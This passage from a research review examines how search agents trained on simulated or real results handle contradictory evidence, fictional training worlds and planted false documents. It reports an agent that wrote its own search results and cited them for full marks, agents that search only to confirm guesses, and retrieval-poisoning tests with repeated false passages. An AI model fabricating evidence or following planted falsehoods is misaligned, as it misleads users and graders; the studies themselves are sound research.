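In one SSRL transcript, an agent was asked when Philadelphia last won the Super Bowl. It wrote three sets of search results for itself, cited them as confirming 2017, and got full marks. It ignored a contradictory claim in one of the results that the team hadn't won "since 1980", a year when it didn't win either. The Philadelphia Eagles won again in February 2025, so an agent that looked this up and changed its answer would have scored zero.

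### Right and wrong beliefs in one score

An average also mixes questions where the agent's belief was right before it searched with questions where it was wrong. The earlier grid of four cases separates them, but none of the accuracy tables for ZeroSearch, SSRL or TTRL does. Here is how two very different agents could get the same score on 1,000 questions, with invented figures:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
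|---|---|---|
| Right from memory, still right after searching | 180 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Wrong from memory, right after searching | 200 of 800 | 280 of 800 |
| Total right | 380 | 380 |

Agent A keeps its correct answers when it searches but seldom corrects a wrong one. Agent B corrects many more wrong answers but loses half of its correct ones. If simulated training turned a model like B into a model like A, the published averages wouldn't change. Researchers could make the table for a real agent just by running it with and without search and counting the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Fan and colleagues have both sets of answers for the SSRL models, but they report only the totals.

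### Facts newer than the agent

At least one test has used facts that a simulator-trained agent could not have learned in advance. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) builds its questions from the differences between two copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts. One batch of 300 questions covers changes from late 2021, which the models had probably read about, and the other covers changes between May and August 2025, after the models' training text ended. The systems tested include SSRL agents, Search-R1 agents trained on Wikipedia, and plain retrieval-augmented generation.

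| Method | Qwen-2.5 3B, 2021 facts | Qwen-2.5 3B, 2025 facts | Llama-3.2 3B, 2021 facts | Llama-3.2 3B, 2025 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 11.7 | 2.8 | 17.0 | 3.3 |
| Plain retrieval | 36.3 | 16.1 | 26.7 | 13.2 |
| Search-R1, base | 38.0 | 21.0 | 44.9 | 18.8 |
| SSRL | 35.7 | 14.0 | 45.3 | 18.4 |

With the Qwen model, SSRL got 3 fewer questions right than Search-R1 out of 300 in the first batch, which covered older facts, and 19 fewer in the second, which covered newer ones. Even plain retrieval did better than SSRL on the newer facts. This pattern would be expected if training on its own text had made the agent worse at learning from documents. But it did not appear with Llama, where SSRL and Search-R1 scored within a point of each other in both batches.

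The two model families may differ in how well they handle self-written results, or the Qwen gap may be partly luck, since 19 questions out of 300 is only about twice the difference that chance would typically produce. All the scores fall sharply from 2021 to 2025. The paper notes that the second batch may also contain harder questions, so comparisons within a batch are more reliable than comparisons between batches.

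The questions in *LiveSearchBench* come close to testing how agents handle surprising sources. Some are about new facts, such as where a future conference will be held, so the agent has no belief to correct. Others are about facts that changed between the two copies of the database, so the agent may remember the old value while the page gives the new one. Testing whether agents trust their existing beliefs over search results requires the second group, but *LiveSearchBench* reports results for both groups together. It also includes no ZeroSearch agents.

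Another way to rule out memory is to test agents on invented facts. In *ReSeek*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) took ordinary test questions and replaced the real names with made-up ones, such as "Lila Starling" for Taylor Swift. They then had a language model write encyclopedia articles about the invented people and added these to a copy of Wikipedia. With 7 billion parameters, the ZeroSearch agent answered 3.1% of the questions correctly and the Search-R1 agent 3.4%. With 3 billion parameters, they answered 3.0% and 3.7% correctly.

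The ZeroSearch agents are slightly behind in both cases, but every method scored so low that the comparison means very little. The best agent in the study scored 6.1%. Li and colleagues' other ZeroSearch scores match the ones Sun and colleagues had already published, so they aren't an independent check. No model can have a prior belief about Lila Starling, so the test measures whether an agent can pick up a new fact, not whether it will abandon a belief it already holds.

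### The missing conflict test

No published experiment appears to give a ZeroSearch or SSRL agent documents that contradict its beliefs and compare it with an agent trained on real results. The closest work uses other agents. *EchoSpec* (2026) tests a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent and three ordinary Qwen models on 1,114 questions with misleading documents among the search results. *DeepStress* (2026) changes the trustworthiness, relevance and accuracy of the documents that search agents retrieve, then checks whether the agents notice. The same method would suit agents trained on simulated results.

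The agents for such a comparison already exist. The ZeroSearch and Search-R1 teams have both released their trained models, and Zhang and colleagues have compared the two on ordinary accuracy.

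## How trained search agents respond to evidence against their beliefs

To judge whether a simulator makes an agent handle contrary evidence poorly, we need to know how agents trained on real documents handle it. Several studies from 2026 measured this under controlled conditions. They found that these agents often guess first and use search to back up the guess, but also drop correct answers when enough documents repeat a false one. If simulated training does harm, it must make one of these faults worse.

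### Training a model whose belief has a known strength

In most tests of how models respond to contrary evidence, nobody knows how strongly the model held its belief. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training small language models from scratch on nine million puzzle games generated for the study. In a typical game, the player faces a locked chest with a key and a hammer beside it. The key normally opens the chest 80% of the time, but in a small share of games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. Every failed attempt produces the same message, "nothing", so the player can't tell from it whether the cause was bad luck or a changed lock.

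If a share ν of the locks have changed, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this one has changed after k failures with the key:

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

With ν at 5%, the probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes about 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches.

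Before reinforcement learning, the models hedged almost exactly in line with the formula, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. The researchers then rewarded them only for getting out of the room. After this training, the models chose the hammer 10% of the time after one failure, when the key was still the better bet, and 77% after two. The training made them more decisive in both directions and closed 74% to 95% of the gap between their scores and the best possible ones. This counts against the idea that outcome rewards always make a model stubborn.

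The result was different when the researchers changed the original games so that the models rarely saw a player switch to the hammer after two failures. When players switched in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 training runs with small groups learned to switch. When players switched in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned to, and training cut the small probability that the model had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half.

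The reason is GRPO, in which a group of attempts can teach switching only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If q is the chance that a single attempt does this, and N is the number of attempts in the group, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Adding this up over every group gives the expected number of successful groups in a run. One run in ten learned to switch when that number was about 10, half did when it was about 35, and nine in ten did when it was about 80. When the researchers gave the 1-in-232 models four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, almost exactly what the expected number of successful groups predicted.

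The same sum shows how a simulator could matter. The ZeroSearch run priced earlier has 12,800 question slots with five attempts at each. In the worked example from the section on likelihood ratios, a correct document contradicts a false belief on 27% of questions with an independent source, and on 6% with a simulator that shares the agent's errors. The number of successful groups then depends on how often an attempt follows such a document and wins:

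| Chance that one attempt follows the document and wins | Successful groups, independent source | Successful groups, simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 169 | 38 |
| 30% | 2,875 | 639 |

The threshold of 35 applies only to the puzzle world, not to search. But if an agent almost never follows contrary documents at the start, the simulator could easily stop it from learning to. If it follows them fairly often, both kinds of training give it plenty of practice. Later tests show that language models abandon answers quite readily when a document disagrees, so the second case is probably closer to the truth.

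Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also found that learning was nearly all or nothing. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools on none of the nine test rules, and in 53 it learned to switch on all nine. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. If search agents generalize in the same way, a simulator might teach an agent to accept corrections about perfume by contradicting it only on other subjects.

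These models are tiny, with at most 85 million parameters, and they learn from their own failed moves instead of from documents. A preliminary check on OLMo-3-7B, a real language model with public training checkpoints, gave similar results for single decisions. The final version switched after one failure 95% of the time for weakly held rules and 74% of the time for strongly held ones. The model couldn't play whole games well enough for the researchers to train it on them.

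### Searching to confirm a guess

*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using a search engine. In prior-driven reasoning, the agent settles on an answer from its parametric knowledge and searches mainly to confirm it, as the agent that searched for Sam Peckinpah by name did. In evidence-driven reasoning, the agent changes what it does next based on what it reads, as the agent that read about Britney Spears and then looked up her birthplace did.

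The researchers had GPT-5.5 read the question, the retrieved passages, the agent's reasoning and its answer, then label each attempt evidence-driven or prior-driven. They compared their own agent with one trained by IGPO, a method that rewards each search for making the correct answer more likely. Both trained on a local search service like the one in Search-R1, with no simulator. The IGPO agent became more prior-driven as training went on. By the end, GPT-5.5 labelled only 29.9% of its attempts on the test questions evidence-driven and the rest prior-driven. About four in ten of its correct answers were prior-driven.

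The closed-loop argument predicts this behavior, and here it appears in an agent that never read a simulated document. But the labels are rough. Under its instructions, the judge counts an attempt as evidence-driven if the agent uses a document to "verify, revise, or construct" its answer, and as prior-driven if the document only confirms it. Verifying and confirming are hard to tell apart. The judge also has no record of what the agent would have answered before searching, and the researchers planted no contrary documents, so many prior-driven attempts may be harmless cases where the agent remembered the right answer.

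The label is least informative for wrong answers. If the IGPO agent got about 45% of the questions right, which is roughly its average word-overlap score, the published rates imply that only about 6% of its wrong attempts were evidence-driven. In some of the other wrong attempts, the agent will have kept its own belief despite the evidence, but in others the search engine probably returned nothing useful and the agent had to guess.

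Guo and colleagues' remedy is to reward the agent for being influenced by what it reads. After each search, they calculate how probable the agent's next step was with the document visible, and again with the document hidden from the model's attention:

score = (1/m) × [log P(next step | document visible) − log P(next step | document hidden)]

Here m is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the next step. Suppose the agent reads that Curious is Britney Spears's fragrance and then searches for her birthplace. The word "Britney" might have a probability of 0.9 with the passage visible and 0.05 without it, which adds ln(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9, to the sum in brackets. If the agent searches for Beyoncé's birthplace despite the passage, the score is around zero or negative.

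The researchers added this score to the usual reward for a correct answer and tested each part separately. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter agent:

| Reward | Relied on supporting evidence | Relied on irrelevant or contrary evidence | Average word-overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 37.2 |
| Influence of documents only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 43.0 |
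| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 50.4 |

The baseline of 37.2 may be weak, because another agent that the team trained with ordinary GRPO scored 42.9. As the middle row shows, rewarding influence alone made the agent rely more on good evidence, but it also more than doubled its reliance on bad evidence. The influence score doesn't separate surprising sources from false documents, so training also needs to check answers against the answer key.

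The score would also be of limited use in a closed loop. If a simulator had written that Curious was Beyoncé's fragrance, an agent that already believed this would search for Beyoncé with or without the snippet. The score would be near zero whether the agent had read the document carefully or ignored it, so it could not be used to distinguish the two during training.

### Agents that search when they don't need to

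*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite problem, an agent searching too much. The agent was rewarded only for correct answers, and by step 50 it searched in almost every attempt. The share of searches it made after already finding enough evidence climbed to about 50%. The share of questions it could answer without searching also rose, from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so it was increasingly looking up things it already knew.

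An agent that searches constantly can still be prior-driven, because it can issue a query without using the result. If the agent already believes that Spears was born in McComb and looks it up anyway, the search is unnecessary by Tang and colleagues' measure and prior-driven by Guo and colleagues'. The growth in answers from memory may help explain why prior-driven attempts became more common in the IGPO agent, since attempts that start from a guess earn the reward more often when more of the guesses are right.

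A fixed penalty for each search didn't solve the problem, because the agent stopped making searches it needed and its training collapsed at around step 250. Tang and colleagues instead have the agent attempt each question both with and without a search engine. If enough of the attempts without search are correct, they penalize every search on that question. If only attempts with search succeed, they penalize only the searches beyond the fewest that a successful attempt used. The resulting 7-billion-parameter agent answered 48.7% of test questions correctly with an average of 0.97 searches, compared with 42.9% and 1.25 searches for Search-R1.

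This method is safer than the entropy rule that Fan and colleagues used for SSRL, because the answer key determines during training whether the agent's memory is good enough, so a confident mistake doesn't let the agent skip the search. After training there is no answer key, and the agent can miss its own confident mistakes, as it can under the entropy rule.

### When the documents are wrong

Unlike these measurements, *EchoSpec* uses documents that contradict the agent on purpose. It adds them to the 21 million Wikipedia passages that Search-R1 agents search. For each of 1,114 questions that require several facts, a language model wrote a short passage stating a plausible wrong answer, then up to eight paraphrases of it, called echoes. The Wikipedia passage with the right answer stayed in place, so an agent that kept looking could find it.

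They then took the questions that each agent had answered correctly without echoes and counted how many switched to the false answer. One echo changed 29–48% of the answers, and eight changed 58–66%. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did no better than one with 7 billion. Echoes of the right answer, written in the same words, raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%. So the agents mostly followed whichever claim appeared most often.

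The echoes worked largely by crowding out the real evidence. The search tool returned three passages per query, and the echoes took the top places. Search-R1 also stopped sooner, making 1.9 searches per question instead of 2.5. Among three 7-billion-parameter agents examined in more detail, the share of attempts that reached the real passage fell from 53–72% with one echo to 20–31% with eight. The agents switched their answers in 70–85% of attempts that didn't reach the real passage, and in 25–34% even when they did reach it.

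Eight paraphrases of one claim are dependent sources, as are five snippets from one simulator. Agents trained on Wikipedia already give such paraphrases too much weight, so agents can make this mistake without training on a simulator.

The team also concludes that reinforcement learning makes agents more likely to follow echoes, because Search-R1 switched four to five percentage points more often than the Qwen model it was built from. But chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size, since the percentages cover only the questions each agent initially got right, about 200 for the Qwen model and 300 for Search-R1. When the team retrained the same Qwen model with Search-R1's method, it switched 63% of the time in one run and 69% in another, compared with 61% before training.

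A wider comparison of released agents includes ZeroSearch, which was trained on simulated results. With eight echoes, ZeroSearch changed 72.9% of its correct answers and Search-R1 changed 69.1%. ZeroSearch also reached the real passage about half as often (on 7.3% of questions, compared with 13.3%). This seems to be the closest published work comes to the missing conflict test. It suggests that the agent trusts documents slightly too much, as the planted answer would lead us to expect, rather than relying too heavily on its memory. But the gap in switching is small, and the agents had found their original answers by searching, so those answers weren't necessarily what they believed beforehand.

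*DeepStress* shows more clearly what agents do when their memory is good and the documents are bad. It replaces the search engine with a language model, Gemma-4-31B, for testing rather than training. The model writes one document for each query, and can make it false, irrelevant or suspicious-looking. *DeepStress* tested 12 systems, including Search-R1, on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, a harder set built on documents too recent for the models to know. Across all settings, there were 33,600 runs.

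Even when every document was factually wrong, the agents answered many of the HotpotQA questions from knowledge stored in their weights, which was the right response when that knowledge was correct. The measurement is imperfect because a document can contain serious errors and still include the right answer. Three people who checked 50 of the documents agreed with the intended label for factual accuracy 85.5% of the time.

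Several open-weight agents also answered confidently from pages with obvious signs of unreliability, such as a web address on a list of fake news sites. The researchers varied one property at a time, so these pages were otherwise accurate. An agent that trusted them would often have been right, even though it had poor grounds for doing so.

### When the agent's belief is wrong

The most important case for the closed-loop argument is an agent with a false belief and a search engine that can correct it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, created this situation in 200 small fictional worlds, each with a question that no model could answer from memory. One question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three firsthand records from the time support the correct author, Dagny Vantiel, and three later attributions support Maren Corvane, so a careful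 reader can work out which to believe.

In some runs the user suggested a wrong answer, saying they believed it was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The agent could search and open documents up to eight times. The table shows how many percentage points each rate fell compared with runs that had no suggestion. Contrary documents are those that support the right answer.

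| Model | Accuracy | Found a contrary document | Opened a contrary document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Xiao and Yu left a tenth model out of this comparison because too many of its responses were missing.

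The same wrong suggestion caused different failures in different models. The two GPT models, Luna and Sol, mostly searched for the suggested name, so they often missed contrary documents. Luna found one in only 20.5% of its runs and Sol in 34.5%, compared with about 76% for each without a suggestion. The share of Luna's queries that contained the wrong candidate's name rose from 14% to 79%. This is the Peckinpah mistake again, but here the search tool matched keywords, so a query containing a name was especially likely to return pages that supported it. Qwen3-Next usually found the contrary documents but didn't open them. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku mostly opened them but still chose wrong answers. MiniMax chose the wrong candidate in 45% of the runs where it had opened a contrary document, compared with 23% without a suggestion.

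Instructing agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 30 points for Luna, 40 for Sol, 23 for Qwen3-Next and 30 for GLM-5. It lowered MiniMax's accuracy by 10.5 points, although MiniMax opened contrary documents more often, so getting an agent to read contrary documents helps only if the agent can judge what it reads.

The user supplied these beliefs, so part of the effect may be deference to a person. When the models had to state their own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and the only detectable change was GLM-5's improvement. That doesn't show that a model's own beliefs are harmless, because a model has no real belief about the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Xiao and Yu also tested the models as released by their developers, so they couldn't control how each had been trained.

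Other experiments in the same study show agents forming beliefs during a search and then sticking to them. Nine models chose the wrong candidate 7.6 to 66 points more often when the first page of results listed its document above the right candidate's. The order rarely mattered when the models got all the evidence in full at the start. Fan and colleagues saw something similar in SSRL agents, which benefited from a real result when it came first but not when it came last.

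Some agents also had trouble leaving an unproductive line of search. Qwen3-Next moved to a productive line in 87% of runs that started with ten irrelevant steps, but in only 23.5% of runs that started with ten steps down a dead end. Most other models changed course much more readily.

*EchoSpec* tested whether agents accept corrections from real text. It edited the Wikipedia passage containing the answer so that it gave a different one, and marked the new answer as correct. Search-R1's accuracy on the edited passages was about two thirds of its accuracy on the originals, compared with about half for the Qwen model it was built from. If training on Wikipedia had taught Search-R1 to trust its memory, it should have done worse than Qwen here. It did a little better, but neither group of questions is large, and the calculation doesn't isolate the questions where the model remembered the old answer.

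### When nobody has the answer

If an agent doesn't know the answer and the documents don't contain it, the agent should keep looking or admit that it can't tell. *EchoSpec* tested this by removing the passages that supported the answer to each question and telling the agents that they could abstain. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 47% of these questions. After 100 steps of training with Search-R1's reward, that fell to between 3% and 14%.

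The reward explains the fall, because a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, so guessing costs nothing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs λ points, an abstention scores 0 and a right answer scores 1. An agent with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p) × λ from answering, which is better than abstaining only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 0.1 for a wrong answer, the agent should answer if it is more than about 9% sure, and with a penalty of 1 it should be more than 50% sure. Ordinary GRPO loses the size of the penalty when every attempt in a group fails, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, if a group has two abstentions and three wrong answers, the abstentions get an advantage of +1.22 and the wrong answers get −0.82, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 10. The team therefore subtracted the average without dividing.

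They combined this reward with examples of agents searching past the echoes to the real source. With eight echoes, the resulting agent switched away from 28.9% of its correct answers, compared with 58.8% for the untrained Qwen model, and it reached the real passage on 25.8% of questions instead of 7.1%. But the training also seems to have made the agent slightly harder to correct. Its accuracy on the edited passages was 13.5% and 16.9% on the two test sets, compared with 15.0% and 19.3% for Search-R1, partly because it sometimes abstained when an edited passage contradicted its memory.

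### Where the results disagree

The four-case grid shows which of these findings actually conflict. Guo and colleagues' labels don't record whether the agent's belief was right, so they can't be matched to single cases and the table omits them.

| Case | Study | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Belief right, document right | Tang and colleagues | Searched for things they already knew |
| Belief right, document wrong | *EchoSpec* | Gave up most of their correct answers to eight echoes |
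| Belief right, document wrong | *DeepStress* | Answered many questions from memory although every document was false |
| Belief wrong, document right | Xiao and Yu | Six models lost 15 to 44 points of accuracy, and three lost nothing detectable |
| Neither has the answer | *EchoSpec* | Mostly stopped abstaining after training |

The two results for wrong documents disagree most clearly, probably in part because the two tests involve different kinds of "right belief". The *EchoSpec* questions are hard, and even the best released agents got only about a third of them right with an intact corpus, so many of those correct answers probably came from a passage instead of memory. When the echoes hid the passage, the agent had no other source for the answer. HotpotQA questions often concern well-known people and places, so an agent is more likely to know the answer and notice that a document is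 wrong. If so, the agents resist false documents where their own knowledge is strong and follow them where it is weak, roughly as a sensible reader would.

The finding that training makes agents rely more on their prior beliefs is harder to reconcile with the finding that they follow whatever claim comes up most. Both could result from rewarding only a correct final answer. An agent trained this way has no incentive to compare answers once it has a likely candidate. It would keep a candidate from memory whatever the search returned, or copy one from the first page of results and stop searching. The shorter searches in the echo tests and the loss of abstention both fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it by following one agent through both situations.

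The puzzle models look like an exception, since the same kind of reward taught them to weigh evidence well. Their memory couldn't show whether a particular lock had changed, so they could earn the reward only by paying attention to their failures. A search agent can often earn it without using any evidence, because its memory already holds the answer.

### What remains for a simulator to explain

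Agents trained on real documents already use search to confirm their guesses, so the same habit in a ZeroSearch or SSRL agent wouldn't show that the simulator caused it. In Xiao and Yu's tests, a wrong suggestion lowered one model's score by 43.5 points but didn't lower another's, even though the worlds and tools were identical. This difference also suggests that the source of the search results may not be the main influence.

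Simulation could still strengthen the habit of trusting prior beliefs. None of these studies compared how two matching agents, one trained on simulated results and one on real ones, handle contradiction. Real Wikipedia passages also differ less from simulated results than they seem to, because the models probably read most of Wikipedia before their search training. If agents become prior-driven because their training documents rarely contain anything new to them, this cause applies to both Search-R1 and ZeroSearch, and a simulator with the agent's own errors is the extreme case.

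If that account is right, a simulator-trained agent should do worse than the real-document agents on the same measures. Guo and colleagues' judge would have to classify clearly more than 70% of its attempts as prior-driven, and the agent would have to keep clearly less than two thirds of its usual accuracy on the edited Wikipedia passages. If the agent only matched those figures, the reward would be a more likely cause of the weakness than the simulator.

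## Training environments that supply facts the model does not hold

If an agent learns little from documents that repeat what it already believes, one remedy is to train it on facts it cannot have learned beforehand. The Qwen team tried this in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. Its simulator can imitate a search engine, but the team warns against training search agents that way, because the simulator would make up plausible facts that the agent could later take as true. Instead, the team has the simulator describe an entirely invented world.

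The warning rests on argument alone. The team didn't train an agent on plain simulated search and then check which false statements it had absorbed. Still, the argument is useful for understanding what the remedy should achieve. An agent can't answer questions about an invented world from memory, so it has to search. Since the invented facts have no real counterparts, the agent shouldn't confuse them with facts about the real world.

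### How to build a fictional world

The team built about 1,000 such worlds with an automated pipeline:

1. Collect real documents about a field, such as the smartphone market, to serve as a pattern.
2. Design a fictional database on that pattern and have a language model fill it with 300 to 500 invented rows.
3. Run a query on the database in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and record the result as the correct answer.
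4. Have a language model write an ordinary question that matches the query.
5. Check that the facts look realistic, with consistent price ranges for example, and that a real search can't find them.

The SQL step keeps the answer key exact. To answer how many phones under $300 one company launched in 2029, for example, the database software counts the rows. A language model invented the rows, but the count doesn't depend on what any model believes about phones.

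During training, the simulator starts from a short description of the world and writes search results that fit it. In one example, the description says that 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030, and the simulator writes matching population records and news articles. Details that aren't in the description come from the simulator's own weights, as they do in ZeroSearch. Here they can't be wrong about the real world, but they can contradict one another, and it isn't clear how often they do. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of training environments, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) say that researchers have good methods for checking whether synthetic environments are correct but have done much less work on how faithful they are.

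The simulator is also instructed to withhold information. Its snippets must "tease information without fully answering", so the agent has to open pages with a second tool to get a full answer. Each page of results mixes highly relevant, moderately relevant and background items. The simulator was trained to withhold information using search examples that each included the question, the correct answer and an instruction not to leak the answer. In ZeroSearch, by contrast, the simulator gets the answer so that its "useful" snippets can contain it.

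Some of these worlds overlap with the real one. Some are set in the future, such as a 2029 smartphone ranking that uses real brand names with model numbers that don't exist. An agent that absorbed this ranking would have a false belief about real companies, and the realism checks make that belief more plausible. These worlds therefore protect less against confusion than worlds in which every name is invented.

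### Gains on real search tasks

The team tested its agents on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that ask an agent to collect information from the real web and arrange it in a table. Item F1 scores individual cells, and row F1 scores complete rows. The agents were two Qwen models that had general training but no training as simulators.

| Agent | Item F1 before | Item F1 after | Row F1 before | Row F1 after |
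|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 34.02 | 50.31 | 13.72 | 24.21 |
| 397 billion parameters | 70.11 | 73.98 | 45.69 | 51.74 |

Neither agent used a real search engine during this training, so the skills they learned in invented worlds carried over to the real web. The larger model gained less, though it had less room to improve.

The team also trained the smaller model on a live search engine and compared the two runs over their first 60 training steps. The agent trained in the fictional worlds reached an item F1 of 50.3, and the live-search agent reached 45.6. The comparison seems to use only one run of each kind, and the live-search agent might have caught up with more training. Measurement noise may also account for a little of the gap, since the same untrained model scores 34.02 in one table and 33.38 in another.

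### Invented facts or withheld snippets?

The fictional worlds differed from live search in at least two ways. Their facts were invented, and their snippets left out the answers. The agents' behavior suggests that the snippets had a large effect. Both agents learned to make fewer queries, from about 5 per attempt to about 3.5. But the agent in the fictional worlds went from opening 2.5 pages per attempt to 4, while the live-search agent fell to 1.5 because real snippets often contained enough information.

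Opening more pages helps fill in a large table, so the withheld snippets could explain the agent's lead on WideSearch even without the invented facts. A simulator could withhold answers about real companies just as easily.

To separate the two effects, the team would have needed to run a plain simulated search engine, with real-world facts and ordinary snippets. It never did. Its summary says that the gain on WideSearch far exceeds what uncontrolled simulation achieves, but for search it used the full design from the outset. It based that decision on tests with other kinds of tools:

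| Training of the 35-billion-parameter model | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulated tools, no special instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulated tools, with instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

Tool Decathlon and MCPMark test whether agents can complete tasks with real software. The simulator's instructions, which included injecting errors and withholding intermediate results, clearly helped. But the tests don't show that invented facts are better than simulated real ones. Plain simulated search has a better record elsewhere, since the ZeroSearch agents scored about as well when searching with Google as agents trained on real results.

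Another experiment in the same paper gives a further reason for doubt. The team trained the smaller Qwen model to predict what a tool would return, using records of real tools. This training involved no searching and no invented worlds, yet it raised the model's item F1 on WideSearch from 33.38 to 46.17, a gain of 12.79 points and nearly four fifths of the gain from the fictional worlds. The two kinds of training may teach different things, but a model can evidently improve a lot on WideSearch without learning anything from invented facts.

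### Invented facts without a simulator

Removing the simulator is one way to isolate the effect of invented facts. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate fictional people linked by family and friendship, and to write an article about each person from a template. The program also uses rules to generate questions, such as who is "the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice", and their exact answers. The agent searches the articles with an ordinary search tool, and no language model writes any of the training material.

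Training in these worlds helped all four models tested on real questions, even though the worlds contain no real facts and almost no variety of language. The word-overlap score of Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters rose from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA, and from 16.2 to 35.4 on FRAMES, a harder set that can require up to 15 steps. Agents trained on the same number of real Wikipedia questions did better on tests based on the 2018 Wikipedia. On newer tests their lead shrank, and for the Qwen models it disappeared.

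The researchers also used a pair of tests called SynthWorlds, which ask matching questions about real names and invented ones. A model that relies on memory should do better with the real names. The table shows how much better each model did, calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Advantage with real names, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion parameters | 8.0 | −1.5 |
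| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion parameters | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 7.0 | 8.4 |

Kabra and colleagues say that training on fictional content closes the gap, while training on real Wikipedia preserves or widens it. They think this is because agents trained on Wikipedia can rely on facts they have memorized. The gap closed for the two Qwen models, but it barely changed for Llama and didn't shrink for Phi-4-mini, so the effect depends on the model.

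Invented worlds can have their own shortcuts. When the questions described people by rare attributes, the agents learned to paste the description into a single query, which found the right article. This made them worse at real questions, because they stopped breaking questions into steps.

SearchGym, from Zhang and colleagues, lies between these two designs. Its facts come from a knowledge graph, a network of invented people, places and organizations and the links between them. A language model writes a Wikipedia-style page for each of about 3,600 entities. Unlike ZeroSearch's simulator, it writes them once, before training, so the agent finds the same text each time it returns to a page. To make sure that the answer to every question can be found, SearchGym keeps a link only if at least 5 of 15 queries for it retrieve the right page.

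Zhang and colleagues call this a "closed-loop" environment, meaning that the questions, pages and answers all come from the same graph. The graph doesn't come from the agent's beliefs, so the loop doesn't feed those beliefs back to the agent. Using one graph also fixes a problem with the older collections, whose answers may be missing from the corpus or out of date.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained in SearchGym averaged 58.56 on seven sets of ordinary questions. ZeroSearch averaged 39.87 with the same starting model, and ASearcher, an agent trained on live search, averaged 54.64. On GAIA, a set of harder research tasks, SearchGym led ASearcher by 3.89 points, which is only four questions out of 103.

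The results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model look even stronger, at 54.96 compared with 30.98 for ZeroSearch, but part of that lead may come from more lenient scoring. The ZeroSearch figures are identical to those that Sun and colleagues published, which were based on exact matches only, while Zhang and colleagues describe scoring answers with a language model that accepts different wording.

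SearchGym's small world also limits how long its facts stay new. It has over 41,000 questions about 3,600 pages, more than 11 per page, and the agents went through the questions up to five times. By the end of training, an agent could have memorized much of the graph. SearchGym's 642 held-out test questions are about the same world, so a high score on them doesn't rule out memorization. The agent's gains on real questions are better evidence that it learned to search, since remembering invented people doesn't help answer them. Kabra and colleagues avoid the problem by testing on fictional worlds that the agent has never seen.

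### Learning to trust every document

An agent in a fictional world has no belief about the answer, so it never has to choose between its memory and a document. Almost every question falls into one of the four cases described earlier, where the belief is wrong and the document is right. An agent that copies every document therefore gets as much reward as one that weighs the evidence.

This could teach the opposite fault from the one a closed loop threatens to teach. Suppose an agent is 98% sure of a real fact, and rightly so, and reads a source like the encyclopedia in the earlier example, which is wrong 10% of the time. If the source disagrees, the belief still has an 84% chance of being true:

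(0.98 × 0.1) / (0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) = 0.098 / 0.116 ≈ 0.84

An agent that had learned to follow every document would give up a true belief in about five out of six such conflicts.

The mixed search results in the Qwen team's worlds give the agent some practice in judging documents, because it has to ignore background items. But those items are irrelevant rather than false, so learning to ignore them doesn't teach the agent to check whether a page is correct.

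The worlds with real brand names come closest to supplying a source that surprises the agent. An agent may expect today's leading phone maker to still lead in 2029, then read that it doesn't. It earns the reward by following the page, which gives it practice in giving up a belief. But the page is always a better guide than the agent's belief, so the agent never practices rejecting a false claim.

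Models are bad at rejecting false claims even without training in fictional worlds. *EchoSpec* found that agents trained on Wikipedia often followed repeated falsehoods. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) found that the accuracy of six leading models fell sharply when one plausible false article was placed at the top of the search results. The models could have found truthful articles but did little extra searching. Nobody seems to have run this kind of test on agents trained in fictional worlds, so we don't know whether such training makes the problem worse.

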